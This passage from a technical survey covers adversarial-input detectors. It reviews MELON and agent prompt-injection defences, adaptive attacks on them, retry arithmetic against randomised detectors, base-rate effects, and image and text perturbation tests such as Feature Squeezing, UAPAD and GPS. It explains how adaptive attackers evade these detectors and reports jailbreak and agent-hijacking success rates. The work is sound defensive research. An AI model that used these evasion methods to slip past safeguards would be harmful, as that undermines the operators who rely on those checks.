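MELON, another of the 12, is closer to a perturbation test. It protects agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, that is a warning sign, because the calls probably came from instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

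The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, saw a similar jump. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, the strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

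Frontier models now resist static attacks well. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried about 50,000 static attacks, such as ciphers and role-play templates, on each frontier model in its study. At most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites.

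Nasr and colleagues advise people who propose a defence to spend time attacking it themselves and to make it easy for others to attack. They also recommend testing by humans who know every detail of the defence. On a subset of their scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. Counting any participant's success favours the humans, but a defender also has to withstand the best attacker.

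*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defence's policy. The evaluators report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down. The protocol also explains how to interpret either outcome, and a success rate near zero counts as evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong and optimised.

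UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers of large models state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then list the safeguards and gather evidence on them. Outside parties should produce or review some of this evidence, which can include fixed tests as well as live attacks. Developers should also plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can invalidate an old result.

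Even with good guidance, a test of this kind can't prove that a detector is robust. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

### Random detectors and repeated attempts

Tramèr's definition assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input. A detector that draws new noise each time may flag an input on one run and pass it on the next, so a robustness claim has to be about probabilities. The usual choice is to average over the noise. The attacker picks δ without knowing the next draw, and the defender claims, for example, that no δ gets past the detector more than 1% of the time.

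This claim covers a single attempt. If an adversarial input gets through with probability q and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 1%, an attacker who submits the same input 100 times has a 63% chance of success.

In the earlier linear example, an input 0.5 units past the boundary changes label in about 16% of noisy copies. Suppose the detector makes 10 copies and flags the input if any of them changes label. All 10 keep the wrong label about 18% of the time, so q is about 0.18, and ten attempts raise the attacker's chance of at least one success to 86%. With 100 copies per test, q is practically zero at this distance, but an attacker who moves the input a full unit past the boundary gets through 10% of the time.

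Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. If a classifier draws fresh noise for each query and labels an input correctly with probability p, it labels N submissions of that input correctly with probability p^N. If the defender draws the noise once and reuses it, the average accuracy on a first attempt is the same, but resubmitting the input gives the same result. They tested this on a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a small photograph. Against repeated attempts, the version with fresh noise was less robust than the one with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

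An attacker who learns a fixed noise pattern can still design an input around it. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a second model to clean it up. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection came from the cleaning and very little from the randomness.

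A defender could also derive the noise from a secret key and the input, so that identical inputs always get identical noise. An attacker then can't get new noise by resubmitting the same input, but can by changing one pixel or adding a space to a prompt. Repeated attempts are therefore hard to rule out by design, so evaluators should report how many they allowed.

Chat models also add randomness, because they usually sample their replies. CAISI tried attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 57%, the rate after 25 would have been practically 100%. The tasks differed widely, and some attacks kept failing no matter how often CAISI repeated them. The formula above should therefore be used with the value of q for each attack, because an average q over many attacks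 can give a badly wrong answer.

Attackers who rarely succeed on a single attempt can succeed much more often when they retry. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes figures in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another company in the comparison, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

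### When attacks are rare

Robust risk describes what happens to each input. How many alarms will be genuine also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are adversarial, so an operator can't work this out from robust risk alone.

In the earlier example, one prompt in a thousand is adversarial, and the detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Per million prompts, it raises 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms are correct.

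A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 1,000 adversarial prompts, 2.0% of its alarms would be right. Lowering the false positive rate makes far more difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance. Shire and Kim found the same for prompt injection. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of their best detector's alarms were correct. When one in a thousand was, 7% were correct.

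A 5% false positive rate is common in research papers but too high for most services. *PromptShield* (2025) tested a detector that caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, and doubted that any model provider would want to deploy it.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the researchers use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary agent runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of MTK, a detector that reads a model's hidden layers, so that it flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

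Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms but left some attacks undetected. On one Llama model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. Nearly all these attacks scored higher than most ordinary prompts but below the threshold, which was set so that only 5% of ordinary prompts exceeded it. An attacker who knew this would use that family. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a false positive rate of 1%, measured on realistic traffic. At that false positive rate, none of the four detectors of this kind that they tested had an average detection rate above 42% across the families.

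False alarms also limit what an operator can do about repeated attempts. An attacker whose prompts get through 10% of the time sets off nine alarms, on average, before the first success, so suspending accounts after a few alarms would stop many attacks. But at a 5% false positive rate, an ordinary user who sends 20 prompts a day sets off about one false alarm a day. At 0.1%, the same user sets one off about every 50 days, so several alarms in a short time from one account are a good reason to act, though an attacker can get around this by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

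## Can a second adversarial perturbation expose the first?

Early perturbation detectors simplified the input or added random noise, neither of which requires knowing the direction of the attack. Later detectors search for a second adversarial perturbation, assuming that the first attack has changed how easily another can succeed.

### Simplifying the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial inputs. Their detector removes some of this detail and checks whether the classifier's output changes. One method rounds every pixel to fewer levels. With only two levels, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Another method replaces each pixel with the median of its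 neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after simplification. If "cat" falls from 90% to 30% and "dog" rises from 10% to 70%, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. Different simplifications work better against different attacks, so the detector tries two or three and keeps the highest score.

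Xu and colleagues report that this caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 86% on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. These are averages, and detection rates differed widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. It caught only 21% of images from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and 55% from the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats smaller steps. Xu and colleagues suspected that these two older, cruder attacks were harder to detect because their larger changes survive the simplification better.

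They tried an adaptive attack only on the digits. With no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded 68% of the time, but many of the images were unrecognisable. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, it succeeded 1% of the time. Digits are an easy case for this defence because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. On ImageNet photographs, Yu and colleagues later found that an adaptive attack reduced the detection rate to 0.3% or less at a false positive rate of 20%. The attacked photographs were therefore more stable under simplification than ordinary ones.

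### How class scores move under noise

*The Odds are Odd* uses random noise, but measures changes in the scores instead of waiting for the label to change. If the classifier labels an image y, the test looks at the gap between the score of every other class z and the score of y. It then measures how far noise moves that gap on average:

g(z) = average of [score_z(x + η) − score_y(x + η)] − [score_z(x) − score_y(x)]

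Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". The scores are 9 for dog, 7 for cat and 1 for truck. When random noise is added, they average 8.5, 8 and 0.8. The label is still "dog", but cat has gained 1.5 relative to dog, while truck has gained 0.3. Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse even without an attack, so the test compares each gain g(z) with its usual range for ordinary images labelled "dog". It flags the image if any gain is unusually high, and the class with the largest excess is a good guess at the original label.

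The scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the last hidden layer, so g(z) also measures representation shift, specifically how far h(x + η) − h(x) goes in the one direction that separates class z from class y.

On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of ordinary ones for the best network. On ImageNet, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images for each of five networks, with false positive rates below 2%. A second classifier trained on the values of g(z) recovered the right label for 92.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, while the undefended network got 2.6% right. Adding noise and using the new label would not have achieved this, because noise raised the probability of the true class but on average never made it the highest.

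The attacked images were farther from the nearest boundary than natural images were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. If the boundary were flat, this greater distance would have made them more stable. *The Odds are Odd* explains the result by the shape of the wrong class's region, a narrow cone surrounded by the original class. This agrees with the curvature that Bell and colleagues inferred.

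When the attacker accounted for the noise, the detection rate for the same CIFAR-10 network was 71.4% at a false positive rate of 4.5%. Tramèr and colleagues then reduced the detection rate to 0% with changes of the same maximum size, and their attack fooled the classifier every time.

They attributed the earlier success to two properties of the images that standard attacks produce. Attacks that minimise the change produce images close to the decision boundary, where noise often reverses the label. Attacks that maximise the loss produce images that the model misclassifies with abnormally high confidence, so adding noise can lower the scores a lot. Either property makes g(z) large, but an adversarial image doesn't need to have either, and an attacker who knows the test can avoid both.

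### Stable under noise, yet a few steps from another class

Yu and colleagues accepted that a noise test alone would fail and paired it with a search. Their detector, published under the title *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, makes three measurements:

- Δ is the total change in the class probabilities when the detector adds Gaussian noise to the image. On ImageNet the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1.
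- K_t is the number of steps that projected gradient descent takes to turn the image into a randomly chosen other class.
- K_u is the number of steps it takes to leave the current class for any other.

The detector flags the image if any of the three measurements exceeds its threshold. An image therefore passes as ordinary only if it is robust to random noise and a directed attack on it succeeds quickly.

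The two requirements are compatible because the input has many dimensions. Suppose a photograph with 150,528 values lies 0.5 units from a flat boundary. A change of 0.5 units aimed straight at the boundary always reaches it. The noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39 units, which is nearly 80 times that distance, but almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. The part that points at the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the chance that the noise crosses is Φ(−5), less than one in three million.

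Pushing an attacked image deeper into the wrong class helps it pass the noise test but increases K_t, the number of steps needed to move it out of that class. In Yu and colleagues' own attack, K_t began to rise above its natural range at almost the same point as the images became stable enough to pass the noise test. After 400 steps of optimisation, the middle 40% of K_t values for attacked images hardly overlapped with that for natural images.

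Even if the boundary were flat, an attacked image could pass both tests by sitting on the wrong side, exactly as far from the boundary as a natural image. The detector depends on real networks having no such points, or on attackers being unable to find them.

### What the original experiments found

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When attackers knew the classifier but didn't know about the detector, and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 (about 8/255), it caught at least 97.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. With a limit of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion, the detection rate was 90% for one attack and 57% for another.

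The 49% detection rate against their own adaptive attack, at a false positive rate of 20%, is for the 0.1 limit. The fall from 97.6% therefore reflects both a larger change to the image and an attacker who knows more. With the 0.03 limit, the adaptive attack lowered the detection rate to 57%, compared with the 20% that flagging images at random would have caught.

The adaptive attack's own step size determined which test it failed. These are the detection rates for one version of the attack, with each column set to a false positive rate of 20%:

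| Attacker's step size | Noise test alone (Δ) | Search towards a chosen class alone (K_t) | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Evading one test made the attack fail the other, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. In the first row, the combined detector caught fewer attacks than the noise test alone, because the same false-positive allowance was split across three tests.

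On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell to 37% at the same false positive rate. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise, and small images have fewer dimensions, so they are relatively farther from a decision boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore recommended the detector only where natural images are both stable under noise and close to another class.

Checking an ordinary ImageNet photograph took about five seconds, including 4.5 for the untargeted search. A service that receives 100,000 photographs a day would need about six machines running at that speed around the clock just for detection. Attacked photographs took less time, between one and four seconds on average, so most of the delay falls on innocent users.

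### The 2020 re-test and the trouble with counting steps

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector again under the original limits. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and the detection rate were both 0%. Some wrongly labelled images are therefore stable under noise and also, by the detector's count, only a few steps from another class.

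They had become suspicious because, in the original results, two standard attacks that usually perform within a few percentage points of each other had got past the detector 8.5% and 32% of the time. The explanation was in the code. Projected gradient descent normally takes steps of a fixed size in this setting, so the number of steps gives some indication of distance. In Yu and colleagues' version, the step size depended on the size of the gradient, and the detector's own search worked the same way.

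The gradient's size depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues say it is typically 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident, and up to 1 when the top two classes are almost tied.

A two-class example shows the effect on a search that tries to leave the current class. Suppose two networks both place an input 1 unit from the boundary. In the first, the gap between the two class scores grows by 0.4 per unit of distance, which gives a confidence of about 60%. In the second, it grows by 11.5 per unit, which gives a confidence of about 99.999%. The gradient of the loss is the growth rate multiplied by one minus the confidence, so it is about 0.16 in the first network and 0.00012 in the second. The search's initial step is therefore nearly 1,400 times as long in the first network as in the second.

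K_u therefore rises with confidence as well as distance. Yu and colleagues saw this problem on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was so confident about natural images that the untargeted search took far too many steps on them, and K_u detected none of the adaptive attacks. The search towards a chosen class is less affected at the start, because its gradient is large when that class has a low probability.

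Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with fixed steps, but they left open whether it would have been robust. Even with fixed steps, a step count gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Twenty steps of length 0.005 cover at most 0.1 units, and if the search path bends, the nearest boundary may be much closer than that. *The Odds are Odd* measured distances more directly, using an algorithm designed to find the nearest boundary and a final search to locate the crossing precisely.

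### Continuing the first attack

The gradients computed during a second attack can also help reveal the first. In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) built on Goodfellow and colleagues' view that attacks exploit the near-linearity of networks. They expected a network to behave more linearly around an image that had already been attacked. In a perfectly linear region the gradient points the same way everywhere, so they measured how much its direction changes.

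The detector runs six steps of BIM on the received image and computes the gradient at the start and after each step. It compares the seven gradients pairwise by cosine similarity and reduces the results to two numbers for a small classifier. If someone has already attacked the image in the same way, the new steps continue that attack and the gradients agree closely from the start. On an ordinary image, the steps begin a new attack and the gradients agree less. For each attack size, fifty training images and their attacked versions were enough to fit the classifier.

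The signal grows with the size of the first attack, so the detector is most likely to miss small perturbations. For the image network ResNet-152, the detection rate against BIM was 5% when the attacker could change each value by up to 4/255, 21% at 8/255 and 92% at 16/255, with a false positive rate of 1.4%. For Swin Transformer, a newer network, the detection rate was 77% at 8/255.

The second attack also has to use the same norm and loss as the first, and the first must have used the target network's gradients over many steps. On ResNet-152, the method detected 2.3% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, barely above its false positive rate of 1.6%. Zhou and Patel present the result as a trace of one family of attacks and do not claim that it is a general defence.

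Zhou and Patel discuss an adaptive attack on their test but didn't run one. They argue that it would be impractical because the attacker would need second derivatives, and a full matrix of these for one ImageNet image takes 84 GiB of memory. This argument is weaker than it sounds because software can differentiate through a gradient without storing the whole matrix. Yu and colleagues did so in one of their own adaptive attacks, which took about 31 seconds per image. Attacking Zhou and Patel's test would take more computation because it uses more gradients, but the size of the matrix doesn't show that the test is robust.

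### One perturbation for every text

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, moved the search out of the detector's daily work. They credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing in 2017 that a single "universal" perturbation can fool an image network on most natural images. Their detector, UAPAD, computes one such perturbation for a text classifier in advance and then tests every incoming text with it:

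1. The defender takes sentences from an unrelated dataset and adjusts their embeddings until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each of them.
2. A gradient search finds one vector η of fixed length that raises the total loss when added to all these embeddings.
3. For each new text, the classifier runs once on the embeddings x and once on x + 0.5η. If the two labels differ, UAPAD flags the text.

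The defender runs the model and can therefore change the embeddings directly. The procedure needs none of the classifier's training data, so a company can use it on a model it received without the private training data. The strength of the perturbation acts as the threshold, so the defender doesn't have to set a separate one. Gao and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 throughout and chose not to tune it.

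UAPAD is based on the idea that word-substitution attacks leave a text near the decision boundary because they try to keep it close to the original. A moderate perturbation then changes its label, while most ordinary texts keep theirs. But Gao and colleagues look for a perturbation η that drives most predictions to one fixed class, which is hard to reconcile with this account. In a two-class task, pushing a text towards the class it already has shouldn't change its label, so UAPAD should miss every attack that moves a text into that class. The reported results are better than this suggests, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why.

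They tested UAPAD on BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify texts, using three standard word-substitution attacks. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three attacks, where accuracy is the share of all texts, ordinary or attacked, that the detector judged correctly:

| Dataset | Successful attacks only | Failed attacks included |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 82.5–87.4% | 78.8–84.9% |
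| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 81.2–84.1% | 77.5–79.3% |
| AG News (news in four categories) | 94.4–95.8% | 86.3–92.0% |

UAPAD had the highest accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons with four other detectors. Gao and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but if half the test inputs are attacked, the rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. For SST-2 with failed attacks included, this gives a rate between 16% and 20%. The estimate is rough, because a few of the pairs of scores reported for the other datasets are impossible on an evenly split test set. If it is approximately right, UAPAD raises too many false alarms for a service in which attacks are rare.

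The method adds little time because the model can process the original and perturbed versions of each sentence in parallel. Checking 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for classifying them without detection. One rival detector took 77 seconds. Running both versions still doubles the computation, so a service whose processors are already fully occupied would slow down.

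Gao and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They generated all the attacked texts in advance, using attacks that did not account for η, so UAPAD's accuracy figures apply only to attackers unaware of the defense. An attacker with access to the model could compute a similar η and check a text against it before sending it. Because η is the same for every input, UAPAD also lacks the small protection that fresh noise for each input would give.

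### Easy to disturb or hard to disturb?

UAPAD flags a text when a directed perturbation changes its label easily, while Yu and colleagues' search flags an image when a directed attack has trouble changing its label. Both criteria can work because UAPAD detects inputs that an attacker moved just past the decision boundary, and Yu and colleagues' search detects inputs moved well beyond it.

In the linear example, suppose that ordinary inputs lie between 1.5 and 2.5 units from the boundary. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, and a search moves 0.25 units per step. An ordinary input then changes label in at most 0.13% of noisy copies and takes between 6 and 10 steps to reach the boundary. An attacker starts with an input 2 units away on the correct side:

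| Distance past the boundary | Total distance the attacker moves the input | Noisy copies that change label | Search steps to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 42% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | practically 0% | 16 |

The noise test catches only the first input, as would a fixed push of 1 unit towards the boundary, the counterpart of UAPAD. A search that flags anything above 10 steps catches only the third. No test catches the second input, because its distance from the boundary is typical of ordinary inputs.

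Experiments on real networks show the same reversal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, applied a range of simplifications to ImageNet photographs and measured how much the classifier's output changed. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The averages for two of the simplifications were:

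| Simplification | Ordinary images | Carlini–Wagner attack | BIM attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels per colour | 0.062 | 2.602 | 0.014 |
| Median smoothing | 0.159 | 2.961 | 2.012 |

Under rounding, the images from the smallest-change attack were about 40 times as sensitive as ordinary images, while the BIM images were less than a quarter as sensitive as ordinary ones. A detector that flagged large changes caught all of the smallest-change images but only 9% of the BIM images. The BIM images probably lie farther past the decision boundary, because BIM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. Liu and colleagues didn't measure distances to the boundary, so this is an inference. It would also explain Feature Squeezing's poor results against BIM on CIFAR-10.

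In the second row, median smoothing moved the BIM images far more than ordinary ones, although they had been so stable under rounding. Smoothing probably removes part of the attacker's pattern, which moves the image back towards its original class even from deep inside another. Whether attacked images move more or less than ordinary ones therefore depends on the defender's perturbation as well as the attacker's. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on the results of nine transformations. It flagged 94% of attacked images, and 92% of its alarms were correct. They trained and tested it on the same three attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

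Attacks with the same name can leave images at very different distances from the decision boundary. The "CW" attack in Yu and colleagues' experiments uses the loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack, but instead of finding the smallest change that works, it keeps changing the image within a fixed limit, and the image ends up far past the boundary. The search towards a chosen class took 3.5 seconds on these images, compared with 0.4 seconds on ordinary ones. A detector that does very well against "CW" in one paper may therefore fail against "CW" in another.

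The type of network matters too, since the signal was reversed in Bell and colleagues' single-layer networks. A defender who sets a threshold on only one side is guessing how attacks on that particular network will end.

Flagging both unusually low and unusually high values removes the need to guess which side attacked inputs will fall on, but it splits the permitted false positives between two thresholds. It also still misses an attacked input that is as stable as an ordinary one. Making such an input requires a larger change, so a strict enough limit on the attacker's changes would rule it out. The limits in Yu and colleagues' experiments were not strict enough, because Tramèr and colleagues found images within those limits that passed both kinds of test.

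## How are shifts in a model's internal representations measured?

Most detectors in the previous section measured changes in labels or class probabilities. The representation shift, which is the distance between h(x) and h(x + η), can carry more information because a hidden layer may hold hundreds of numbers even when the classifier has only two classes. But the defender has to choose a layer, a vector, a distance measure, a scale and a threshold, and each choice affects which inputs look suspicious.

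### The layer and the vector

The last hidden layer is a natural place to measure the shift, because an attack has to change the model's answer and its effects should be clearest near the output. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) describes an attack as moving an image's representation away from the prototype of its true class and towards that of a wrong one.

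The layer where an attack shows up most strongly varies between networks. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary images with attacked versions of them at every stage of 12 networks from the ResNet and VGG families. On CIFAR-10, the difference usually grew most between the last hidden layer and the class scores. On ImageNet, it grew most between the third and fourth blocks of layers in the ResNets, and between the input and the first block in the VGG networks. A layer that works well for detecting attacks on one network may therefore work poorly on another.

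For text, each layer holds one vector per token, so measuring a shift also requires choosing which vectors to use or how to combine them. The simplest option is to average them, as Tuck and Verma do. Averaging gives vectors with the same number of dimensions for texts of any length, but it dilutes local changes. If masking a word changed only that word's vector, the average would move ten times as far in a 10-token text as in a 100-token one. In a real language model, changing one word also changes the vectors of the others, so the dilution is less regular. A detector can instead read only the last token's vector, which is common for jailbreak prompts because a chat model predicts the start of its reply from that position.

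### Three distances

Suppose the representation has two numbers and h(x) = (4, 0). One disturbance moves it to (8, 0) and another to (4, 3).

The Euclidean distance is the straight-line length of the change, which is 4 for the first disturbance and 3 for the second. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors:

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The first disturbance only stretches the vector, so its cosine distance is 0. For the second, the cosine is 16/(4 × 5) = 0.8, so its cosine distance is 0.2. The two measures rank the disturbances in opposite orders.

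Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much ordinary data vary in each direction. For a change Δ it is √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means dividing each part of the change by its standard deviation before calculating the length. Suppose that ordinary shifts have a standard deviation of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second:

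| New representation | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 0.2 | 6 |

Mahalanobis distance agrees with cosine distance here, but if the two standard deviations changed places it would agree with Euclidean distance.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance depends on what the length of a representation means in the network. If the class scores are plain weighted sums of the last hidden layer, doubling that layer's vector doubles every score, so the label stays the same but the classifier becomes more confident. Only Euclidean distance reflects this change, so a defender who expects attacks to produce unusual confidence may prefer it.

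Mahalanobis distance needs the most data because it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 131,328 separate entries for a 512-number layer. Detectors also often use it without perturbing the input. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes methods that model where each class's ordinary representations lie at each layer. These methods can measure how far h(x) is from its class, but that distance describes where h(x) lies, not how far it shifts when the input is perturbed.

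### Scale and threshold

Raw distances from different layers aren't comparable. A layer with 10,000 dimensions will usually produce a larger Euclidean shift than one with 100 because the distance sums over more terms. Yun and colleagues correct for this by dividing the squared distance by the number of dimensions. They also convert each score to its rank among the scores of ordinary images, which puts two unrelated measurements on the same scale.

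To set the threshold, they score n ordinary inputs that they haven't used to build the detector. For a false positive rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th. A new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, and only 50 of them lie above the threshold. The expected false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as future ordinary inputs resemble those in the sample.

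That guarantee is an average over possible samples. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly set a 5% threshold from 100 images, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and in one sample in twenty it was above 8%. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points. For a target of 0.1%, which a service with few attacks might need, the rule requires at least 999 ordinary inputs to give a finite threshold.

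### Masking the important words

Tuck and Verma's Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS) tests the inputs of text classifiers:

1. The detector calculates how strongly the loss for the predicted class depends on each word's embedding, and ranks the words by the size of this gradient.
2. It masks each of the top 20 words in turn and measures the cosine distance between the averaged last-layer vectors before and after.
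3. It records two numbers for every word, the shift and the size of the gradient, in the order of the text. Words it didn't mask get zeros.
4. A small recurrent network reads this sequence in both directions and decides whether the text is ordinary or attacked.

The recurrent network has to learn from attacked texts, so this approach loses one of the advantages of perturbation tests. Tuck and Verma used 5,000 texts, half of them attacked, for each combination of dataset, attack and classifier. The defender also needs access to the classifier's gradients.

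The tests of GPS used two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on film reviews, business reviews and news articles. The attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. The tests included only attacks that had fooled the classifier. GPS's accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations of model, text type and attack, ranging from 75.5% to 96.8%. A detector that measures how steeply the loss rises around a text averaged 85.7%, though it beat GPS in four of the six tests against BERT-Attack.

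These results don't include false positive rates. If GPS made as many mistakes on ordinary texts as on attacked ones, its average false positive rate would be 11.5%, which is too high for most services.

Masking random words lowered average accuracy by 11 points to 77.5%, even though attacked texts were still about twice as sensitive as ordinary ones on average. Choosing the right words therefore seems to matter for individual texts. However, the random version also replaces the gradient sizes given to the recurrent network with a constant. Gradient sizes reflect how confident the classifier is, and word-substitution attacks often stop soon after the label changes, when confidence is low. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing the gradient sizes rather than from changes in the shifts. Testing the network with the gradient sizes but without the shifts would settle this.

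Against BERT-Attack, versions of the GPS detector that were better at finding the altered words were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, there was no such relationship (−0.10), although GPS detected this attack best. GPS may be detecting some other effect of misspellings.

Detectors trained on DeepWordBug transferred poorly to BERT-Attack, with the F1 score falling from 0.943 to 0.649. Transfer in the other direction worked well. Changing from one review dataset to the other lowered the score by at most 0.05. GPS needs fairly little computation, since masking 5 words gave more than 98% of the performance of masking 50 in a test on RoBERTa.

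Tuck and Verma report no adaptive attack. An attacker with the same access could try several substitutes for each word and keep the ones that shift the representation least when masked. How much this would reduce accuracy is unknown.

### Large shifts between a few layers

Yun and colleagues first compare an attacked image with its clean original, which a defender can't do in practice. They measure the squared distance between the two representations at each layer, corrected for size, and divide it by the distance at the previous layer. For example, if the distances at four successive layers are 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.99, the growth factors are 1.1, 8.2 and 1.1, and the middle step accounts for 79% of their sum.

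The limit for each step is three standard deviations above the average growth factor under harmless changes (cropping, flipping and random noise). Across the 12 networks, 3.6% of harmlessly changed images exceeded the limit for at least one step, compared with 87.5% of attacked images. For attacked images, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total on average. The paper gives no matching figure for harmless changes, so the evidence that attacks cause unusually large growth is stronger than the evidence that this growth is unusually concentrated in one step.

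At test time the detector has only one image, so it looks for indirect signs of the same pattern.

The recovery test uses the image without perturbing it. Small networks, trained on ordinary images, reconstruct each earlier layer's representation from the last layer's. If an attack has changed the last layer in a way that doesn't fit the earlier layers, the reconstruction should be inaccurate. Suppose the reconstruction error at some layer is at most 0.1 for ordinary images, and an attack moves the real representation there by 1.0 but the reconstruction by only 0.3. By the triangle inequality, the error is now at least 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the reconstruction moved as far as the real representation, the error might not rise.

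The recovery score combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they fall across m layers:

RT = (log m − H) × log(average error)

Here H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax converts them into shares. H is highest when all the errors are equal. Four errors of 2 give H = log 4 and a score of 0. Errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6 have a slightly lower average but a score of about 0.82.

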